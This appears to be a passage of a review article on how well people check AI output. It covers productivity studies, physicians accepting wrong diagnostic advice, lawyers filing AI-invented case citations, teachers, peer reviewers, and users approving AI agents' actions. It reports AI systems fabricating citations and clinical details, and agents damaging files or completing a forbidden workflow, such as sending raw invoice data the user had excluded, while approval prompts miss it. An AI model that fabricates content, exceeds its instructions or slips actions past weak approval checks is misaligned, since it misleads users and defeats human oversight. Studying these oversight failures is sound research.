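In harder work, high performers can gain more than low performers. Merola and colleagues describe a field experiment in which entrepreneurs received AI advice. The average effect was small, but high performers benefited and low performers could end up worse off. The difference depended on how well they turned generic suggestions into actions suited to their own business. The studies compared here differ in many respects, so they support, but don't prove, the idea that skill at evaluating output drives the gains.

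### Why are the gains hard to find in company and national figures?

Gains of 15% on a task have mostly not yet appeared in firms' output, though they eventually should. Merola and colleagues describe a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that workers reported saving about 3% of their hours with AI chatbots, but official records showed no detectable change in earnings or hours within two years of ChatGPT's launch.

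The time savings are small as a share of all workers' hours. In the United States, users reported saving 5.4% of their weekly hours, or 1.4% of all hours worked once non-users are included. The figure was also 1.4% in a survey of 5,512 Korean workers. A gain of that size is hard to detect among the other things that change a firm's output from year to year.

Workers don't necessarily use the time they save to produce more. In the Korean survey, people who reported larger time savings were not much more likely to report more output, and respondents spent much of the saved time on breaks and other leisure at work. Merola and colleagues also cite research on Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, in which people spent less time on email and documents while their meetings stayed the same.

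Some gains may exist without appearing in the statistics. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) points out that firms usually take time to reorganise around a new technology, and that national accounts may understate its contribution when the benefit is better quality. The slightly higher ratings from Alibaba customers, for example, would be hard to detect in GDP.

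The review bottleneck described in the previous section may also explain some of the missing gain. Merola and colleagues cite research on open-source projects in which AI increased code contributions but also lengthened team discussions. None of the national surveys measures the bottleneck's effect separately, so nobody knows how much of the missing gain it explains. The Korean results suggest that leisure accounts for a good part of that gain.

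### Did the checking cause the gains?

Nearly all these studies compared work done with and without AI, and a person was involved in both cases. They can show that output rose when people were free to check and correct the AI, but not how much of the increase came from the checking. Measuring that would require a third group in which the AI's output went to customers without human review.

The support study gives some evidence that review was not the main source of the gain. Workers who followed the AI's suggestions more closely gained more, though they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Workers also remained more productive during outages of the assistant than before they had it. They had no AI output to review then, so part of the gain must have come from what the assistant had taught them.

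The consulting experiment suggests that better checking could have helped a lot on its one misleading task, where using AI made consultants less accurate. One group of AI users received brief training in how to use GPT-4. The training changed how they worked with the model, but it did not vary whether anyone checked the answers or how much time they had to check them.

None of the experiments described above in support, writing, consulting or software varied the human review of AI output. The Los Angeles court study, covered in a later section with other research on lawyers, offers more direct evidence of what review contributes. So do comparisons of human–AI teams with AI working alone, because they show what the person added. A company that sees output rise after giving its staff reviewed AI drafts can't tell whether its reviewers are worth their cost until it runs the same kind of test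 on its own work.

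## How often do physicians accept wrong AI advice?

Some of the best evidence on over-reliance comes from medicine, because researchers can often establish the right diagnosis and so know which AI advice was wrong. In most of the studies below, physicians accepted between a third and three quarters of the wrong advice, depending on the task and how researchers defined acceptance. Few of these studies followed real patients.

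### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes (short written descriptions of fictitious patients). They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o and conventional reference sources, but didn't have to.

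A random half of the physicians received unaltered suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

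Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group had written them. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, and sensible next steps. The most likely diagnosis carried by far the most weight, and the researchers also reported its score separately.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (full score) | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
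| Top-choice accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the first gap is 8.3 to 19.7 points. GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less here than in most studies because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

The averages also understate the effect of wrong advice, since the second group had correct advice on three of its six cases. If these physicians did as well as the comparison group on those three, they scored only about 62% on the three with wrong advice, on either measure. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some never looked at the advice.

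The trial's main limit is that nobody worked without AI. Both groups had ChatGPT, according to the plan in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). Suppose a doctor would get 60% of cases right alone and 85% with correct advice. A score of 60% with wrong advice would mean she lost useful help but did no worse than she would alone, while a score of 40% would mean the wrong advice made her less accurate. The gap between the trial's two groups combines the loss of correct help with the harm from wrong advice, and the data can't separate them.

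The loss of correct AI advice could account for much of the 14-point difference. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan, in which 58 physicians with AI training worked on similar tasks. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. If AI had been worth the same 29 points to Qazi's participants, they would have scored about 56% without it, which is less than the 62% estimated above for the cases with planted errors. This is a crude comparison between different groups of doctors and possibly different vignettes, so it doesn't show that the wrong advice was harmless, but it does mean that the 14 points can't be treated as the damage done by AI.

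*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops again include the loss of correct help, because the comparison is with right advice rather than no advice.

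### Dermatologists who answered first

The August 2026 dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues can separate the two effects because each physician answered every question alone before seeing the AI's answer. The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The AI system, CORA, showed its answer alongside passages it had retrieved from medical guidelines and a textbook. Physicians marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

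The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

In this study, the physician was initially right and CORA wrong in 48 cases. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (an RSR of 64.6%) and abandoned it in 17. Those 17 make up most of the 23 reversals from a right answer to a wrong one. In the other six, CORA apparently agreed with the physician's right answer and the physician changed it anyway, which can't be over-reliance. When the physician was initially wrong and CORA right, the physician switched in 110 of 171 cases (a RAIR of 64.3%).

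CORA gave a wrong answer in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physician ended up with the right answer in only 31 of those, a detection rate of about 34%. This rate is much lower than the RSR because it includes 44 cases in which the physician was already wrong before seeing CORA's answer. The physician stayed wrong in all 44, but CORA didn't cause those mistakes.

Some of the 110 corrections might have happened without CORA, since physicians may improve an answer by reconsidering the question. No group in the study reconsidered its answers without the AI.

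### When a source seems to support the answer

Displaying sources should make review easier, because a physician can compare the AI's answer with the passage behind it. On average, the passages were a useful guide to whether CORA was right. For the questions that three physicians rated, Chanda and colleagues used the majority rating to determine whether any passage supported CORA's answer. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least one passage supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when none did.

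The physicians' own decisions followed their view of the passages closely:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician first wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician first right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when no source seemed to support it, but they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. For instance, a doctor choosing a treatment for one form of rosacea might read a passage that recommends the treatment CORA chose, but for a different form.

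Physicians still had good reason to give weight to the sources. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the left-hand column. If physicians had switched to CORA's answer every time, they would have been right 121 times instead of 101. However, a persuasive source makes CORA's errors harder to catch.

The 34.8% figure is very rough. Its confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%, and the figure would have been 48% if three more physicians had kept their answers.

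The researchers also didn't assign support at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answer may have judged the passages more generously and been more willing to switch. Their doubt would then explain part of the pattern. The study had no version of CORA without sources, so it can't show whether displaying them increased or reduced over-reliance overall. Chanda and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies answer correctness and source quality separately.

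### Messages and clinical notes

Doctors also review text drafted by AI, which is a different task from weighing a diagnosis. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the replies contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with each error, a detection rate of 25% to 35%. Medical Economics reported that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error.

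The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. A larger share of the errors got through, so they must have edited some drafts without correcting the error. A clinic that counts edits as a sign of careful review would therefore overestimate how many errors its doctors catch. Three quarters of participants said the drafts were safe.

Physicians did better with a tool that drafts discharge notes for emergency departments. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in. One error is far too few to give a reliable detection rate, and a nonexistent splint is probably easier to notice than a subtly wrong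 diagnosis.

The six omissions seem to have been minor, since the same physicians left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes they wrote by hand. More serious omissions would be a problem, though, because a reviewer has to notice that something is missing. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, makes this point. It also gives the most encouraging figure on human review, which cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Dictation is easier to check than diagnosis, however, because the right text is whatever the clinician said.

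*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners (GPs) about their use of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Forty-four percent said they find errors in 10% to 30% of the notes. Asked how much of the notes they correct, 41% said nearly all and 16% said a tenth or less. GPs who correct so little might have unusually accurate scribes or might be missing errors, and a survey can't distinguish the two. About half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor.

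### Do vignettes predict harm to patients?

Wrong advice harms a patient only if the AI gives it, the clinician accepts it and nobody corrects the mistake in time. Experiments with planted errors measure only how often clinicians accept wrong advice, because the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong and the patients are fictitious.

Vignettes could overstate the danger in practice. Half of the cases in one of Qazi's groups came with wrong advice, much more than a usable tool would produce. A doctor treating an actual patient can also examine them again, order a test or ask a colleague, and a patient who doesn't improve may come back.

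But vignettes could also understate how often physicians accept wrong AI advice. The physicians in Qazi's trial had recently learned how to evaluate AI output, and they had 12.5 minutes for each written case, with the facts already collected for them. Chanda's participants answered before they saw CORA's suggestion, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred to the AI more when its suggestion came first.

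The best evidence from real practice comes from 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private healthcare provider. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who train for less time than physicians but diagnose and prescribe independently. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of physicians to review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had requested advice from GPT-4o.

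The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%). Clinicians adopted it fully in 25 of these and partly in 42, or 58% combined. By contrast, they acted on 22% of the advice that would have reduced a risk to the patient.

This doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians are drawn to bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the 37 cases rated as major safety concerns, many turned out to be judgement calls. In most, the model had failed to object to something, such as a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes, which it endorsed. A clinician can "adopt" that kind of advice by carrying on as planned, whereas good advice often requires a change of plan. RSR leaves this problem out, and an experiment with planted errors will usually miss it too, because the planted advice conflicts with what a competent doctor would conclude alone.

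Clinicians included harmful advice from the AI in 67 of the 1,469 records, or 4.6%. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result, but with only 67 cases, a true harm rate of up to about 4% could easily produce none. In the same set of records, the AI's advice fully or partly removed an existing risk in 118 cases. The study had no comparison group, and the reviewers had to infer from the notes what had influenced each clinician.

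*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another study of real consultations, a randomised trial of a chatbot used before specialist appointments. When the researchers tried to classify physicians' notes by whether the chatbot had been involved, they did little better than chance. This is evidence that physicians didn't routinely copy the chatbot's output, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

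Only a trial that follows patients can measure harm directly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in the same Kenyan clinics from April to July 2025 with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. A newer version of the tool, also based on GPT-4o, checked the notes automatically and showed a red alert for critical concerns. The researchers counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed more urgent care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

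Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of patients whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the AI. Wrong advice seems to have been uncommon. The expert panel examined 1,000 red-alert outputs and judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

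The trial therefore gives no sign that over-reliance made patients worse off overall. But it measured the tool's net effect, so benefits to some patients from good advice could hide harm to a few others from wrong advice. It was also too small to detect rare harms. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in events such as deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

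## Do lawyers, teachers and academic reviewers catch AI errors?

There is less evidence on how well lawyers, teachers and academic reviewers catch AI errors than on how well physicians do. Courts have recorded more than two thousand cases of AI-invented material in legal filings, and researchers have run experiments in all three fields. Only the legal experiment compared a real AI system's answers with correct ones, so it gives the best evidence on over-reliance.

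### How invented cases reach the courts

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and a language model can invent one, complete with a case name, a page reference and a quotation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A federal judge in New York sanctioned two of the lawyers in 2023. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026), they were sanctioned more because they kept vouching for the decisions after the judge questioned them than because they had used ChatGPT.

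Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that existing law supports it, so far as a reasonable inquiry can show. This duty applies whatever tool the lawyer used. In 2024, the American Bar Association, a national lawyers' organisation, issued Formal Opinion 512 on how professional duties apply to generative AI. According to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the opinion calls for lawyers to know the risks of these tools, verify their output and supervise how others use them. It also covers confidentiality, communication with clients and billing.

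The person who must check AI output is often the one who used AI to save time. In early cases, lawyers told courts that they hadn't known a chatbot could invent a case, or that they had treated it like a legal database. Those excuses are much weaker now, but a false citation can still appear among many real ones. Restrepo and colleagues warn that a lawyer who finds the first few paragraphs accurate may check less carefully by the time they reach the invented case.

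Some people seem to start checking AI outputs only after they have encountered an error. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they verify AI citations. Students who had encountered invented citations several times scored an average of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The two groups may differ in other ways. But if people learn to check mainly from bad experiences, they will have fewer chances to learn as models become more accurate.

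Checking also requires access to case law. One of the 17 public defence professionals whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed could not afford Westlaw, a leading commercial database. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes several free alternatives from the Free Law Project. Lawyers who pay for a specialist AI tool still need to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

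Some lawyers may have used AI without meaning to. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian article, which reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". Looking up the case would have prevented the mistake, though a law firm's policy on chatbots might not have.

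Courts continue to punish such errors. Restrepo and colleagues cite *Fletcher v. Experian*, a 2026 decision by the federal Fifth Circuit appeals court, as evidence that judges can sanction lawyers for unverified AI falsehoods under existing rules. Lawyers who are caught don't always check more carefully afterward. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes a Nevada federal case, reported in June 2026, in which lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation had to correct a brief that cited fake cases, and the corrected version contained more fake cases.

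### Why the number of known cases is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of these cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most of the cases do not involve a lawyer's review. In April 2026, the list had 1,345 cases and included 803 people representing themselves, 509 attorneys and 16 judges. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, 2026) reports that the people who filed the false material had most often used chatbots.

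Charlotin explains that *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only after a court has dealt with material invented by AI in a decision. The list therefore does not cover all use of AI in court filings, and it omits fake citations that lawyers find before filing or that nobody notices.

Calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many fake citations lawyers received from AI. Suppose the 509 attorneys had each missed one and no other lawyer had missed any. Lawyers would have caught about 15% of the fakes if they had received 600 and 99.9% if they had received 600,000, and the list is compatible with either figure. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's count reached 100 cases in October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so it isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's.

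The number of new cases has fallen during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, on pace for about 200, though he may find more later. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Greater care by lawyers could also have caused it, and the list can't show how much each contributed.

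Legal work could still contain many AI errors even if fake cases became less common. Hicks points out that the errors range from invented cases to arguments that hurt the client in ways that are hard to notice. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists, but must read it to see whether it supports the argument and know whether the law has changed since. In early 2026, John and colleagues tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, on Indian contract law. It gave the right verdict on all 20 questions about forming a contract, but on only 7 of 10 in an area that lawmakers had changed in 2018.

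### Debt cases in Los Angeles

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of cases with known right answers and a comparison group without AI, both of which Charlotin's list lacks. A default judgment is a ruling for the person who sued, made because the other side never responded. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles receive as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year. Court attorneys check more than a dozen legal requirements in an average of about four minutes per case, and a case file is about 55 pages long.

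The researchers first audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment after human review without AI. Of these, 4% had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10%, the creditor had asked for too much and the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, the court rejected none on the grounds the researchers audited, although six had major defects.

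The team then built an assistant with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each requirement, it recommended "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and linked its explanation to quotations in the case file. Sixty-six law students took an 80-minute training session and then reviewed 12 cases each. Half of them, chosen at random, had the assistant. They worked 25.9% faster than the others, and their accuracy on the average requirement was 5.3 percentage points (6.0%) higher.

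The published accuracy rates also allow an estimate of what the students added to the assistant's work. Each group completed 204 case reviews, each covering seven requirements, for a total of 1,428 decisions.

| Who decided | Wrong decisions (approximate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 165 | 88% |
| Assistant alone | 104 | 93% |
| Students with the assistant | 90 | 94% |

Most of the improvement over unaided students therefore came from the assistant. Human review removed a net of only about 14 more errors, and Worledge and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage over the assistant alone.

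The students caught most of the assistant's errors. To measure over-reliance, the researchers looked for cases in which an assisted student accepted a wrong recommendation but an unaided student judged the same requirement correctly. They found a few such cases for most requirements, but students gained more from following correct recommendations than they lost in these cases. This measure resembles RSR, but it compares two people instead of one person's two answers.

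The students made about 90 errors in total. If they caught more than half of the assistant's roughly 104 errors, they accepted fewer than 52, so at least 38 of their own errors must be cases where the assistant was right and the student's recorded answer was wrong. Some of these may have come from the time limit, because the website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied. But most probably came from students overruling correct recommendations, so under-reliance may have caused nearly as many errors as over-reliance, or even more.

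The overall accuracy figure also combines two improvements, catching more defects and raising fewer false alarms, which matter differently to the Los Angeles court. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 cases in which the judgment was too large, compared with 11 for students without it. For major defects, the difference was only one case, 9 of 11 against 8. Much of the remaining gain came from fewer false alarms. Unaided students wrongly objected to 31% of the filings that had no minor defects, and assisted students to 18%. The court hardly ever rejects a request, so its staff may gain less from fewer false alarms, but they also have more missed defects to catch.

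Students had up to ten minutes per case. Judging from the reported savings, they took nearly six minutes without the assistant and a little over four with it, so even with its help they were slightly slower than court attorneys. They also had a checklist, which court staff do not normally use. Nobody knows whether attorneys would still catch most of the assistant's errors after months of using it at four minutes a case. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court.

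### Teachers and a wrong grade

In *Mata*, someone had to doubt a citation before they could find the error. The error was much easier to see in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), which showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10, along with a list of which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, while the rest saw one with a single correct answer, for which it was 2, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system, and each teacher then gave their own grade.

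The main result is the average distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Grade shown | Said to be a colleague's | Said to be an AI's | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected harsh grades less fully when they believed an AI had given them. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22%, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by 1.38. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient grades, the AI label made no statistically significant difference, though the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed significantly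 between harsh and lenient grades.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes teachers as "significantly less likely to correct" harsh AI grades, but the experiment measured distance, not the share of teachers who made a correction. A larger average distance could mean that more teachers left the AI's 5 unchanged or that they raised it by less, so the result can't be converted into a detection rate.

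Most of the problem also occurred when teachers thought a colleague had suggested the grade. They were still 1.38 points away from the fair grade when the suggestion was a harsh 5, and they were further away when it was too lenient, whether they thought it came from a colleague or from AI. The experiment had no group that graded the exercise without seeing a suggested grade, so it shows how much the AI label changed teachers' corrections, but not how much seeing a suggestion moved their grades away from the fair one.

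The AI label had a larger estimated effect on harsh grading among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology. It added 0.49 points to the distance among technologically confident teachers and close to zero among less confident ones. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the intervals overlap. Still, the result gives schools little reason to assume that the teachers who are keenest to use AI will be the best at checking its output.

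Megalokonomou's explanation is that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The evidence for this is weak. Teachers answered questions about the grader only after grading the work, and they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient grades. They were also slightly unwilling, on average, to let AI grade students' work, yet they left more of the AI's harsh error in place.

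The list of correct answers let teachers easily see when a grade was wrong, so this study tests whether they will overrule such a grade. Essays have no such list, and a teacher with thirty to mark may rely on the AI more. But a teacher who has to read an essay closely might form a firmer opinion and rely on the AI less.

### Reviewers at a machine learning conference

Academic reviewers judge whether a paper's claims are true, new and important, usually without anything like a list of correct answers, and experts often disagree. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers. The experiment's conservative policy banned reviewers from using language models. Its permissive policy let them use models to understand a paper and related research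 or to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

The researchers randomly assigned the policies in two ways, using only papers whose authors accepted either policy and reviewers willing to follow either one. First, they moved 1,686 of 16,877 papers to the conservative policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the ones that stayed under the permissive policy, a difference that chance could easily explain.

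They also assigned 1,920 reviewers to one of the two policies. Because 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, Kim and colleagues could compare the two groups' reviews of those papers without worrying that one group had received better ones.

| Outcome | Permissive minus conservative | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the paper (1 to 6) | 0.002 | −0.067 to 0.071 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 0.004 | −0.064 to 0.072 |
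| Length of review (characters) | 199 | 44 to 354 |
| Quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.007 | −0.112 to 0.097 |

The permissive policy made reviews a little longer but had almost no effect on average scores or confidence. In the comparison between papers, senior reviewers called area chairs rated the quality of reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy. Adjusting for review length removed about half of that difference.

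Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the conservative policy said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one prohibited use. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through AI-text detection software, which classified 48.2% of reviews from the randomly assigned conservative group as human-written, compared with 35.4% from the permissive group. If the policy changed the behaviour of only about 13 reviewers in 100, those reviewers' scores could have shifted by half a point without producing a clear difference between the group averages.

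The experiment can't show how often reviewers over-relied on AI, because nobody recorded which of the AI's statements were wrong or whether reviewers accepted them. Under the permissive policy, 40.7% of reviewers said they had used a model to check a paper's technical correctness. If a reviewer accepted a model's incorrect output that a proof was valid, the data would show only a slightly higher score. That increase could be offset in the average if another reviewer used a model to find a real flaw. One reviewer admitted sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", but the changes may have been for the better.

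Of the reviewers who had used a model, 83.7% said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully. But they may have overestimated how well they checked, as the physicians who called faulty message drafts safe did.

Reviewers also often miss errors when they work without AI. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier test at a major machine learning conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that someone had inserted into a submission. GPT-4 could find certain flaws of this kind. A conference that bans AI to protect review quality may therefore lose some help finding errors that its reviewers mostly miss.

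### Comparing the settings

The four tasks differ in how easily a reviewer can establish the right answer and in who suffers if they don't.

| Task | Is there a right answer? | Can the reviewer check a source? | Who bears the cost of a missed error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing cases in court | Yes, on whether the case exists | Yes, with access to court records | The client, the court and the opponent, and the lawyer if the court imposes sanctions |
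| Reviewing debt judgments | Usually, though trained reviewers sometimes disagree | Yes, in the case file | Mostly the person sued for the debt |
| Grading | Yes for the exercise in the experiment, less often for essays | Yes, in the student's work | The student |
| Reviewing research papers | Sometimes for a specific flaw, rarely for the overall score | Partly, since a proof or experiment may take days to check | Authors and later readers |

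People may not check AI output even when there is a right answer and a source to check it against. Lawyers still file citations to invented cases, although whether a case exists is the easiest question in the table to settle. In the one-task model, looking up a citation takes little effort (r) and a missed error can do a lot of harm (L), so checking is worthwhile even when fake citations are rare. Some lawyers skip the check anyway, or don't realise they need to do it.

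Sanctions shift part of the loss from an AI error to the lawyer, while court staff and teachers usually bear very little of it. ICML also held reviewers responsible for invented content in their reviews. But none of these studies varied who bore the loss, so they can't show how much difference such penalties make.

The tasks also differ in whether someone else is likely to catch errors the first reviewer missed. In a contested lawsuit, the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up a suspicious citation. Authors can reply to an unfair review, and students can complain about a harsh grade, though few will complain about one that is too generous. A second check is least likely in debt cases that end in a default judgment, because the person sued has not responded. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over a debt respond, so the attorney with four minutes per case is often the last person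 who could notice an error before the court orders payment.

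## Do people check what AI agents do before approving it?

Research on how people respond to AI agents' approval prompts suggests that they approve nearly everything, including some clearly dangerous commands. Most of this research concerns software developers, who were the first to use agents heavily. Someone supervising an agent may answer dozens of prompts in a day, often in a few seconds each, whereas court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking a debt case.

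### How approving an action differs from checking a document

A reviewer can read an entire AI-drafted letter before anyone sends it, but an agent works in many small steps, and some of them have effects before there is a finished product to review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose passwords, without leaving any trace in the code the agent produces.

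Approval prompts usually give people little information about what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most show a raw command on a single line, which is much less informative than a plan or a preview of changes to a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, users had switched the prompts off, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

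Even a full description of one action can hide the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice data. The user would need to know what the agent did earlier to see a reason to refuse.

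Some actions also can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew partly on nearly a million agent actions. Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person who approves 125 actions will approve about one that can't be reversed, and its prompt may look like all the others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They recommend that prompts make it clearer whether an action can be reversed.

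### One dangerous command among many routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous action among routine ones. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew researchers were evaluating them but not what they were measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

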